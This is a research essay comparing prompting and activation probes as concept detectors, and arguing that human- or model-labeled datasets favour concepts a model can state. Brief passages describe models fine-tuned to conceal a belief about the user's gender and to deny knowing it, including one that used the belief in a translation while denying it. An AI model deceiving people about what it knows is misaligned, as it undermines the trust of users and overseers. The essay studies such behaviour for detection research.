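# Why labeled concept datasets select for concepts a model can verbalize

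## What a concept detector is and how prompting and probing are compared

A concept detector is a procedure that takes a text a language model has processed and returns a number for how strongly a concept is present. The concept can be a thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a kind of request, such as a plea for help with hacking, or a condition of the model itself, such as being about to lie. Researchers mainly build detectors either by asking the model or another reader about the concept, or by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. To compare these methods, they need texts with known answers. A labeler, either a person or a language model, usually provides those answers by reading each text and deciding whether the concept is present. These labels may favor asking, because a concept that no reader can judge from text rarely gets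 into the dataset.

### One sentence, three detectors

The simplest concept detector is a reader who is asked whether a sentence refers to the concept. Asked whether "We walked across the Golden Gate Bridge before the fog came in" refers to the bridge, a person will say yes. A language model can give a graded answer, because it assigns a probability to every word it might produce next. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used these probabilities to look for environmental, social and governance themes in company reports and news. It asked each model a yes-or-no question, added up the probabilities of the variants of "yes", did the same for "no", and scored the sentence by P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). A model that puts 0.72 on yes and 0.08 on no gives our sentence a score of 0.9. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*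 (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used a different method because models often refused to classify sensitive conversations. It supplied two ready-made continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

The other two detectors use numbers computed inside the subject model, the model whose concepts are being studied, instead of asking a model a question. The subject model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. In models of ordinary size, each list holds thousands of numbers. A researcher picks a layer and treats each of its lists as a vector, h.

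A linear probe is a second list, w, with one weight for each number in h. The dot product h · w multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a squashing function turns the result into a probability. To train the probe, the researcher runs labeled examples through the subject model, compares the probe's outputs with the labels, and adjusts the weights step by step until the mismatch is small. A sentence has many tokens but needs one score, so the probe also needs a way to combine information across tokens. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens, while other designs take the highest-scoring token or only the last.

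The third detector is a reading vector, a direction in activation space that researchers compute from contrasting examples. The commonest recipe is difference in means, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a typical benchmark for this kind of work, write as follows:

w = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

score(h) = h · w

Suppose activations held only three numbers. If the texts about the bridge average (2, 1, 1) and the other texts average (0, 1, 2), the reading vector is the difference, (2, 0, −1). A token from our sentence with activations (2, 5, 1) scores 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. A token from a sentence about a dentist's appointment, with activations (0, 5, 2), scores 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. The middle number is large for both tokens but doesn't affect their scores, because the two groups of texts have the same average there.

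Some researchers use pairs of prompts to create the contrast. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector computed from 16 pairs, each presenting the same task once as ordinary use and once as a test. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's. Pairing helps because both prompts contain the same task, so subtraction largely removes the task's effect and leaves the effect of the framing.

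A probe and a reading vector both use a dot product with a vector w, but they compute w differently. The reading vector's w comes from averaging, which takes no training but doesn't account for activation values that rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a variant that corrects for this by multiplying by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. Such corrections don't help when the examples themselves are misleading. If every positive text mentions San Francisco and no negative text does, either method will produce a detector that partly detects San Francisco.

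### What the labels supply

The probe and the reading vector both need labeled data to find w and to score the resulting detector on a test. Finding w can take surprisingly little labeled data. Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples per concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on as few as one to ten spam emails and 1,750 harmless ones.

A prompted reader needs no training examples, though researchers usually try several wordings before settling on one. A probe learns from labeled examples, which gives it a slight advantage. If it beats the prompted reader, the reason may be the training labels and not the activations. Hazenoot and colleagues therefore included a text-only control, a classifier trained on the same labels but using the output of a separate embedding model (a model that turns text into vectors) instead of the subject model's activations.

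Every detector, prompted or trained, is scored against the same labels, so its score measures agreement with the labeler. A concept for which nobody can label examples gets no score, even if it stands out clearly in the activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features. The features come without names, so somebody still has to look at the texts that activate each one and write down what those texts have in common.

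The Golden Gate Bridge is a favorite example because of one such feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the bridge, and Anthropic reported that it also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It responded more weakly to similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, objects to the feature's name because, with these weaker activations included, most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also said that they picked the features in that part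 of their study for having straightforward interpretations. The autoencoder therefore learns features without labelers, but a reader judges what a feature represents before it becomes a named concept. That reader is now usually another language model, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) document in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

### How AUROC scores a detector

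The three detectors produce numbers on different scales. A dot product of 3 can't be compared with a probability of 0.9, and neither number sets the threshold for counting a concept as present. Researchers therefore use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the texts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure is common in medicine, where *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes the two examples as a person with the disease and a person without it.

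Four texts are enough to compute one:

| Text | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| We walked across the Golden Gate Bridge before the fog came in. | present | 0.9 |
| Fog had swallowed the orange towers at the mouth of San Francisco Bay. | present | 0.4 |
| We walked across the Brooklyn Bridge before the rain came in. | absent | 0.6 |
| The dentist moved my appointment to Tuesday. | absent | 0.1 |

Two positives and two negatives make four pairs. One positive scores 0.9, higher than both negatives (0.6 and 0.1). The other scores 0.4, higher than only the 0.1. The positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half a pair, which matters for readers who answer on a coarse scale. A judge who rated the same texts 2, 1, 1 and 0 would score 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875.

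Because AUROC ignores the cut-off, it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. On the environmental theme, Hazenoot and colleagues found that the answers of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, ranked the sentences almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.969 and 0.980. As yes-or-no answers, however, Llama's were right 86.4% of the time and Qwen's 92.0%. Llama ranked the sentences well but put the cut-off in the wrong place. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many positive cases when few false alarms are allowed. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, but with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

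### Asking the subject model, or asking someone else

"Prompting" covers two baselines that test different things. A researcher can prompt the subject model, whose activations feed the probe, or an outside judge, a different language model that reads the text but has no access to the subject model's internals.

Hazenoot and colleagues put the yes-or-no question to the subject models themselves, the same four models whose activations their probes read. A gap between the prompting and probe scores therefore bears on whether a model's answers leave out something its activations contain, provided the training labels do not explain the gap. Wu and colleagues applied their probes and reading vectors to two small Gemma models from Google, but their prompting baseline used an outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which rated the presence of each concept from 0 to 2. If the judge scores higher, a capable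 reader could detect the concept from the text alone, but the result does not show whether Gemma could have answered the question. A small model's probe may also score lower simply because the judge is better at reading the text.

McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B and compared the probes with prompting that same model and smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, probed Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks and compared the probes with three prompted Gemini models, including 2.5 Flash. The label "prompting" on a results chart can therefore refer to prompting the probed model or a different one.

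### Why the comparison matters

Probes and reading vectors are white-box methods, which need access to a model's activations or weights, while prompting is black-box and needs only inputs and outputs. Often only the developer has white-box access. Each concept also needs its own training examples, and a new model needs a new probe. Probes can also fail when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, and they had to design new types of probe to handle them. If prompting detects a concept equally well, researchers need another reason to accept these drawbacks.

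One reason to use a probe is that it takes far less compute than prompting. The subject model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes use over 10,000 times less compute than a prompted language model of similar accuracy, and McKenzie and colleagues report a saving of around a millionfold in their setting. A company that screens every conversation could want probes for that reason alone, even if they were a little less accurate.

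The more ambitious justification for probing is that activations contain information that prompting cannot recover. This matters most for safety, because a model might conceal something or be unable to report it. The fact that probing uses less compute is not evidence for this claim. McKenzie and colleagues ended their paper with the open question of whether some safety-critical states can be detected only from internal activations. A benchmark on which prompting matches probing seems to be evidence that few such states exist, and *Pando* (2026) found prompting at least as good as every white-box method when models explain themselves faithfully.

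### The argument in three premises

Whether such benchmarks can count as evidence depends on how their concepts got in. The argument that they are biased toward prompting runs:

1. Labeling admits concepts that are judgeable from text, meaning that a reader can tell from the text alone, with good accuracy, whether the concept is present.
2. Concepts of that kind are mostly verbalizable: the subject model can correctly state, when asked, whether the concept is present.
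3. Scores on those concepts therefore understate what activations add elsewhere, on concepts that the labeling left out.

Feldhus and Kopf support the first premise, noting that datasets with human-labeled concepts rule out detecting concepts that are not obvious to a human observer. The second premise is about how well models read, and it should hold more widely as models improve.

A filter like this can decide the result of a comparison in advance. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted their spam probes to detect a distinction the model could already make, so they first asked the model whether each email was spam. They kept a spam email for testing only if the model leaned toward "yes", and a harmless one only if it leaned toward "no". This rule is sensible for comparing probes with one another, as they did. But the model's answers to the question have an AUROC of exactly 1 on the remaining emails,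 because every email it misjudged was removed, so no probe could have beaten them. Labeling by readers is a much looser filter, but it only has to bias the comparison in the same direction for the argument to hold.

Besides a filter, the third premise requires concepts that a probe can decode from the activations, that the subject model cannot state, and that the labeling missed. Evaluation awareness shows how hard such concepts are to identify. The labels in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* record whether a prompt presents its task as a test, which a reader can check by reading the prompt. The prompt's wording does not settle whether the model internally treats the prompt as a test.

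## Judgeable from text, verbalizable by the model, decodable from activations

A detector can therefore recognize prompts that present a test without detecting whether the model treats them as tests. Distinguishing these cases requires exact definitions of the three properties. Let x be a text, and let c(x) be 1 if the concept is present in x and 0 otherwise.

- A concept is judgeable from text for a reader R if R, seeing x and nothing else, can give a score R(x) that separates the texts where c(x) = 1 from those where c(x) = 0.
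- A concept is verbalizable for a subject model M under a question q if M's answer to q about x separates them.
- A concept is decodable from M if a simple classifier, fitted to the activations h(x) on some labeled texts, separates other texts that played no part in the fitting.

"Separates" means an AUROC close to 1, so each property is a matter of degree. The definitions assume that something other than the detector determines c(x). If a labeler's own labels are used as the ground truth, the labeler gets an AUROC of 1 for any concept. Checking whether the labeler judged well then requires a second labeler or an independent record.

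### What each property depends on

Judgeability depends on what the reader knows. A reader can tell that "Fog had swallowed the orange towers at the mouth of San Francisco Bay" refers to the Golden Gate Bridge only if they know the bridge's color and location. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) gives a clearer example, using instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Llama 3.3 70B can decode such strings and Llama 3.1 8B cannot, so the paper uses the smaller model as the outside auditor.

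Judgeability also depends on how much effort the reader makes. A language model computes its activations from the text and its weights, so a reader with the weights and unlimited time could calculate every activation by hand and judge every decodable concept. The term is therefore useful only if we specify what the reader knows and how much time they have. For a labeled dataset, the relevant reader is the labeler, who usually reads each text once, quickly.

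Verbalizability depends on the model and on the question. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with a fixed line width. It broke its lines at about the right column, yet a readout of the words it was internally poised to say contained almost no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered correctly on nearly every trial, and numbers appeared in the readout. Overwriting the number changed the length the model stated but not where it broke its lines. The model used the line length in both tasks, but the length became available for report only when a question required it.

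That paper uses "verbalizable" to describe internal representations that tend, averaged over many contexts, to make the model say a particular word. Here it means only that the model answers correctly when asked. The paper's measurements are still relevant to the difference between reporting and decoding. The part of a concept's vector that was verbalizable in the paper's sense accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Replacing that part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was replaced. A probe can use the whole vector, including the large part that has little effect on what the model reports.

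Decodability depends on the layer, the tokens a researcher reads from, and the kind of classifier. Activations keep a lot of information about the words in a text, so a large enough classifier could work out the concept from that information itself. Its success would be little evidence of what the subject model had computed. The definition therefore allows only simple classifiers, such as linear probes.

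### Why none of the three entails another

A concept can be easy to judge and to state without being decodable. One example is whether the digits of a twenty-digit invoice number add up to a multiple of seven. A person can work this out on paper, and so can a capable model that writes out its steps. A linear probe on the activations from a single reading would probably do no better than guessing, because reading an invoice doesn't require computing that sum.

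With Base64-encoded instructions, a concept can be judgeable by the labeler without being verbalizable by the subject model. This would happen if Llama 3.3 70B labeled the instructions and Llama 3.1 8B were the subject model.

Examples of the opposite, where a model can state something that no reader can judge, are rarer. The most carefully controlled one is a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). They invented 100 imaginary people, gave each a random set of weights for the features of some product, such as a condo or a refrigerator, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training text. When asked how heavily each feature counted, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights driving their choices. Further training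 on accurate self-reports raised this to about 0.75 for products outside that training. Copies of the models that had not been fine-tuned could not guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. However, an outsider who could sample hundreds of the models' choices could estimate the weights, so they are hidden only from a reader who sees too few of those choices.

### Four concepts under the three tests

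| Concept | Judgeable from text | Verbalizable | Decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge | Yes, for a reader who knows the bridge | Yes | Yes |
| Use of a "sum near 92" step in adding 36 and 59 | Only for a reader who has studied the model | No; the model described other steps | Yes, through internal features |
| A trained-in belief about the user's gender | From some replies, not from a refusal | Not when asked directly | Often, depending on the prompt |
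| An arbitrary direction in activation space | No, for an ordinary reader | Barely, even after many examples | Yes, by construction |

The bridge passes all three tests, which makes it a typical benchmark concept and a poor one for telling the methods apart.

The addition case needs more care because it contains two concepts. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) recounts the finding, which came from researchers who traced the computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model activated several mechanisms at once, including one that responds when a sum is near 92, and it produced the right answer. When asked how it had done the sum, it described intermediate steps that did not match those mechanisms. But it correctly reported its steps for another problem, which was to multiply the square root of 0.64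 by five and round down.

Anyone who can add can judge whether 36 + 59 is near 92, and a model can surely state it. But a labeler can't tell from the text "36 + 59 = 95" whether the model used a near-92 step in its computation or carried the one, so they can label the sum but not the step. Once researchers have established which sums trigger the step in this model, anyone who has read their results can predict from the two numbers whether the model will use it. The concept then becomes judgeable from text, even though the model hasn't changed.

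Cywiński and colleagues created the gender case by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B to answer as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Each model has the same belief in every conversation, so positive and negative examples have to come from different models. A reader cannot judge the belief from the user's message alone, but sometimes can from the replies, since advice on health or clothing may reveal it. A bare refusal contains no clue. Internal readouts often identified the right gender during such refusals, but not always, because a model can refuse a question without activating the belief. The wording of the question matters here too. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a newer model of this kind, built on Qwen 3.6 27B, that used the user's gender to choose the right verb form in a translation but denied knowing it when asked.

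For the last case, suppose we pick a direction w at random and call the concept present when h(x) · w is above its median. A probe that uses the same w decodes this concept with an AUROC of 1. That result is trivial because w defines the concept, but it shows that decodable concepts can extend far beyond those people have words for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that some distinctions inside a model may have no human equivalent, even if they affect its behavior. A model could then identify which texts are similar along the direction and still be unable to name it.

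### Why the second premise is mainly about reading

The best support for the second premise, that concepts judgeable from text are mostly verbalizable, is that a subject model that reads as well as the labeler can do the labeler's task. The labeler reads a text and answers a question about it, and the model, given the same text and question, can reach the same answer in the same way. This requires no self-knowledge, so it holds whether or not the model can inspect its activations.

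Labelers leave out concepts they can't judge from text, and how much this favors prompting depends on how well models can report their internal states. If models could do this reliably, prompting would also work on many of the omitted concepts, so leaving them out would give it little advantage. If models can only report what a reader could infer, prompting fails on the omitted concepts. Experiments on whether models can report their own activations therefore bear on how much the omissions favor prompting, as well as on the premise itself.

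### Asking a model to report its own activations

Ji-An and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They adapted it from neurofeedback, in which people see a live score computed from their own brain activity and learn what raises or lowers it. Their texts were 1,200 first-person scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of sentences with human moral labels. For example, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" is labeled acceptable, and the same sentence with "hated" is labeled unacceptable. They used half of the scenarios to find directions in activation space and the other half to test the models.

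To label a sentence, the researchers averaged its activations at one layer over all its tokens, giving a single vector h̄, and projected that vector onto a chosen direction w:

a = w · h̄

label = 1 if a is above the threshold, otherwise 0

They set the threshold at the median, so about half the sentences fell on each side. They then showed the model a series of sentences with their labels, describing each label as a score for "the activation of your brain" without saying which direction it was based on. Finally, they gave the model a new sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the labels 0 and 1.

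Logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe, gave one direction, which best predicted the human moral labels. The other directions came from principal component analysis, which uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the one at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Most of these components had little overlap with the moral direction and no obvious meaning.

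The study covered seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the main reporting results, from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose fastest and highest for the moral direction. Reports on the principal components were less accurate but still well above chance. They were better for the early components, which account for more of the variation, than for the later ones. All reports fell far short of an ideal observer, a classifier with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their activations, within a "metacognitive space" that has far fewer dimensions than the activations.

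The moral direction cannot support that conclusion, because its labels are close copies of human moral judgments. A model that sees mostly kind acts marked 1 and mostly cruel acts marked 0 can learn to sort sentences by kindness and never consult its activations as such. Suppose that the probe agrees with the human labels on 90% of sentences, that a model sorting by moral content also agrees with them on 90%, and that their errors are independent. The model's answers then match the probe's labels whenever both are right or both are wrong:

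0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The model would score 82% at reporting its own activations just by classifying the text. If the model and the probe misclassify the same ambiguous sentences, as seems likely, the score would be higher. Ji-An and colleagues point out that the model has internal access only to the probe's labels, not the human ones, but it can tell a kind act from a cruel one without the human labels.

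The two explanations predict different answers only where the probe contradicts the sentence's moral content. If the probe puts the sentence about loving the baby on the immoral side, a report based on activations should agree with the probe, while a text classifier should label the sentence acceptable. Averaging accuracy over all sentences hides this difference.

The principal components were the better evidence, because no human labels went into them. Singh and colleagues checked them by training a classifier on the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before combining them. Averaged over a sentence, these vectors carry roughly the same information as an unordered list of its words. For the first principal component, the classifier matched or beat the model's own reports, and the other components gave similar results. Although a person could not have named what the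 component labels measured, a simple word-based classifier could predict them, and the model may have done so in the same way.

Singh and colleagues then shuffled the moral labels at random before fitting the probe. This still produces a definite direction in activation space, and full access to the activations would still allow perfect prediction, but the labels no longer follow the moral content. Accuracy fell close to what the models would have scored by always giving the more common label, for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen model. In these experiments, the models could report what a reader could judge from the text, but failed on the direction that could only be decoded from activations. This suggests that the earlier successes came from regularities in the text, though it does not prove that no model could learn to report such a direction.

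### Privileged access

Philosophers call it privileged access when someone can know their own mental states in a way that others cannot. For example, a hungry person doesn't have to watch their own behavior to know they are hungry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states the corresponding hypothesis that a language model interpreting itself can access internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior.

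*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test. A model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper compares accurate self-reports that fail this test to those of a patient who is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The patient can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading.

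Their experiment asked models about sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They almost always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were from the same sentence. The test is severe because temperature acts on the output scores after the network has finished its computation. The activations reflect it only through words already written, so the models' failure is little evidence about quantities that are decodable.

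Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, built on this work to criticize Ji-An and colleagues, who had also asked models to control their activations. In one version of that task, the model wrote a new sentence that was supposed to produce label 1. Since the examples made it plain that label 1 went with good deeds, the model could succeed by writing about a good deed, and an outsider reading the conversation could have done the same. Aoki and colleagues say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two conditions hold:

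1. An outside observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity.
2. The model can access it, because its internal states encode it.

Such a quantity can be decoded from activations but not judged from text, and the model can use it. The researchers' own experiment tried to meet the first requirement by keeping the text fixed. They told a model to maximize a score while repeating one given sentence and nothing else. After each reply, a probe converted the activations into a score from 0 to 100, and the model saw only that number. Each session ran for 50 turns. In one condition, a higher score meant that the activations looked more positive, more acceptable or more true, depending on the dataset. A second condition reversed the scale, and a third gave random scores.

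Four Llama and Qwen models went through sessions on three datasets, with probes at five depths. On the sentiment data, the middle-layer probe's output drifted upward in all three conditions, even when the scores were random. The reward for positive activations beat the reversed reward by a statistically significant margin in 45 of the 120 tests. Standardized effect sizes were all small, below 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, 19 of 30 tests were significant, compared with only 6 of 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment data, where the scores themselves may have affected the probe. In the first condition, the model sees higher scores for sentences that already lean positive, and a run of high scores could raise a sentiment probe's output without any control by the model.

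This experiment tests whether a model can control its activations, not whether it can report them. A person can count their own pulse without being able to slow it, and a model might likewise be able to report an activation that it cannot change. Aoki and colleagues say that success in their task would be evidence of privileged control, but failure does not rule it out. The weak results therefore don't settle whether models can report their activations. The shuffled-label experiment of Singh and colleagues tests this directly.

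Other researchers have changed a model's activations without changing the text, so a reader could not infer the change. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 was told in its prompt that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations. The researchers wrote the opening of its answer, which claimed that it had found one, and in most trials the model then named the planted concept, such as lightning. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a similar design and also interprets the reports as introspective.

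Singh and colleagues accept that such designs rule out the model reading the concept in the text, but they doubt that models recognize an internal change as internal. They added trials in which they emphasized a topic in the prompt and left the activations unchanged. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B attributed 40% of the real internal changes to a planted thought and 38% to the prompt. This objection matters less for concept detection than for theories of introspection, because a model that names "lightning" has still reported something no reader could judge from the text, even if it gets the cause wrong.

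Training might extend what models can report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It cites work by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level internal signals, but left open whether models have privileged access without such training. Most successes so far involve special training or concepts with ordinary names, so they don't make it likely that an off-the-shelf model can describe an arbitrary direction in its own activations.

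### Where the second premise holds and where it fails

If a labeler can judge a concept from text, a subject model that reads as well as the labeler can almost always verbalize it when asked a question that conveys the labeler's definition. This fails when the model reads less well than the labeler, when the labeler knows something the model does not, or when training has taught the model not to answer.

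In this research, the subject model is often a weaker reader than the labeler, because it is a small open-weight model and the labeler is a person or a much larger model. A probe can outperform a prompt only where the subject model has computed the concept but answers badly. The misplaced cut-off of Hazenoot and colleagues' Llama model was a mild case of this. If Llama 3.1 8B cannot decode a Base64 string, however, its activations probably do not contain the decoded instruction either, and a probe would fail along with the prompt.

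Even a model that reads well can fail to verbalize a concept when the labeler knows something it doesn't. A labeler who knows that "Project Heron" is a company's private name for a round of layoffs will mark every message that mentions it. A subject model without that knowledge will miss those messages, while a probe trained on the labeler's examples can learn that the name counts. The same happens when labelers follow a detailed rulebook but the prompt contains only the concept's name. Researchers can often fix this by adding the missing fact or the rulebook to the prompt, which makes the concept verbalizable without changing the model.

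A better question may not help if a model's training discourages the answer. Ordinary safety training has some of this effect, as McKenzie and colleagues found when models refused to classify sensitive conversations. An outside judge can usually classify those conversations instead, because the evidence is in the text. The models trained to hide the user's gender are a harder case. They answer falsely when asked directly, although a reader can infer their belief about the user's gender from some of their replies, and it can often be decoded from their activations.

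## How labeling decides which concepts enter a dataset

The second premise covers only concepts that a reader can judge from text, so it helps the argument only if the concepts in datasets are mostly of that kind, as the first premise asserts. To test the first premise, we can trace how a concept enters a dataset and see what each step leaves out. AxBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, is a good first case because language models did nearly all of the work and the paper prints their instructions.

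### From a feature to a named concept

AxBench's concepts are short descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders trained on two Gemma models. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs such features, had published lists of these descriptions. Wu and colleagues copied the lists in November 2024, taking at most 16,000 descriptions from each. They made four tasks, one for each of two layers in each model, and sampled 500 concepts per task. A typical concept is "References to rental services and associated equipment".

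Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, had written most of the descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which an explainer model names a feature from texts that activate it and an evaluator model scores how well the description fits the feature's behavior. In that paper, GPT-4o mini does both jobs. Both consist of reading, so a feature scores well only if a reader can connect its description with the texts that activate it. A naming prompt in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) requires that a reader be able to predict from the description which new texts will activate the feature, which is very close to the definition of "judgeable from text."

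Many parts of a model fail such a test. Feldhus and Kopf report that in an early attempt to describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or more out of 1 when another model used them to predict the neurons' activations. Autoencoder features are easier to describe than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. But *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found near-perfect descriptions for only about half of the features it checked, and the other descriptions were too broad. For example, a feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every text given to the explainer has the two words together, it will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and the evaluator will give that description a perfect score.

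A feature with a bad description can still enter AxBench. The later steps all use that description, so if it is "Tom", the benchmark would test whether a detector finds "Tom". The naming step therefore leaves out any part of a feature that the explainer missed.

Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's descriptions are "often skewed towards token-level concepts" and miss high-level abstractions, and they partly blame this for the poor scores of sparse autoencoders in their tests. A token-level concept is one that a reader can recognize from particular words or symbols. A reader can find another concept in the benchmark, "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", with little more than a search for the right words. This skew supports the first premise, because it fills the benchmark with the concepts that are easiest to judge from text.

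### Writing the positive and negative examples

GPT-4o mini first assigned each concept to a genre (text, code or math), so that a concept about programming errors would appear in code and not in an essay about code. The researchers then took instructions of that genre, such as a question about why some people choose private schools, from existing collections. GPT-4o mini worked the concept into its answer to each instruction, even if this made the answer less coherent, and avoided words from the concept's description where possible. Each instruction and its answer formed one positive example.

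The answers average around 100 tokens, so a concept that needs more text, such as a slow change of tone over a long conversation, can hardly appear in them. A concept that a writer doesn't know how to put into an answer can't appear either.

The ordinary negatives are answers that the Gemma model under study gave to instructions from all three genres, with no concept mentioned in the prompt. All the concepts share these negatives, which saves money, but nobody checked that a particular concept was absent when choosing them. This does no harm for a concept like rental equipment, which rarely comes up. But the sample also includes "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", a concept so vague that it is hard to avoid in any answer, so many of its negatives probably contain it.

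The test set also has hard negatives, which use a word connected with the concept in a different sense. GPT-4o mini listed up to ten words related to the concept, looked for an unrelated meaning of each, and wrote answers using that meaning. For the concept about mathematical roots, a hard negative might mention the root of a tree. People and language models are good at telling such senses apart when they read. GPT-4o mini could decline to list any words if a concept was too broad or vague, or was a specific technical term. The concept then apparently stayed in the benchmark with fewer hard negatives or none.

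These choices still affect new research. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested a detector on ten concepts from AxBench, which a language model had named from short excerpts in or before 2024. Each concept had 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and two to eight hard negatives.

### Agreement between annotators

When people do the labeling, researchers often give the same texts to two annotators and check how well they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who label at random will also agree on some texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

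κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of texts on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks the concept present. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 texts for two concepts: whether the text mentions a bridge and whether its writer was bored. For each concept, each annotator marks half the texts positive. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

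| Concept | Both say present | Both say absent | They disagree | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text mentions a bridge | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 |
| The writer was bored | 27 | 27 | 46 | 54% | 0.08 |

A common minimum for kappa is 0.60, though *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) notes that many texts recommend 0.80. Researchers who apply either cutoff will keep the bridge concept and drop the boredom concept. Some make agreement a requirement when they design their categories. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a labeled collection of 23.6 billion web pages, requires that annotators, human or model, agree far more often than chance.

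A probe might still detect boredom, because bored writers may leave slight traces in their word choice and rhythm that annotators miss but the subject model's activations encode. The annotators' labels are mostly noise, so to test this, researchers would have to ask the writers whether they were bored.

How well must annotators read for a concept to pass? If each is right with probability a, whichever the true answer is, and their errors are independent, then on a concept that is present in half the texts they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

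p_o = a² + (1 − a)²

Putting this into the formula with p_e = 0.5 gives κ = (2a − 1)². A kappa of 0.84 corresponds to annotators who are right about 96% of the time, and the cutoff of 0.60 corresponds to about 89%. The boredom labels, with a kappa of 0.08, correspond to 64%, so annotators may be somewhat able to recognize a concept that falls below the cutoff. The formula assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. If both annotators take short sentences as a sign of boredom, they will agree more often without being right more often.

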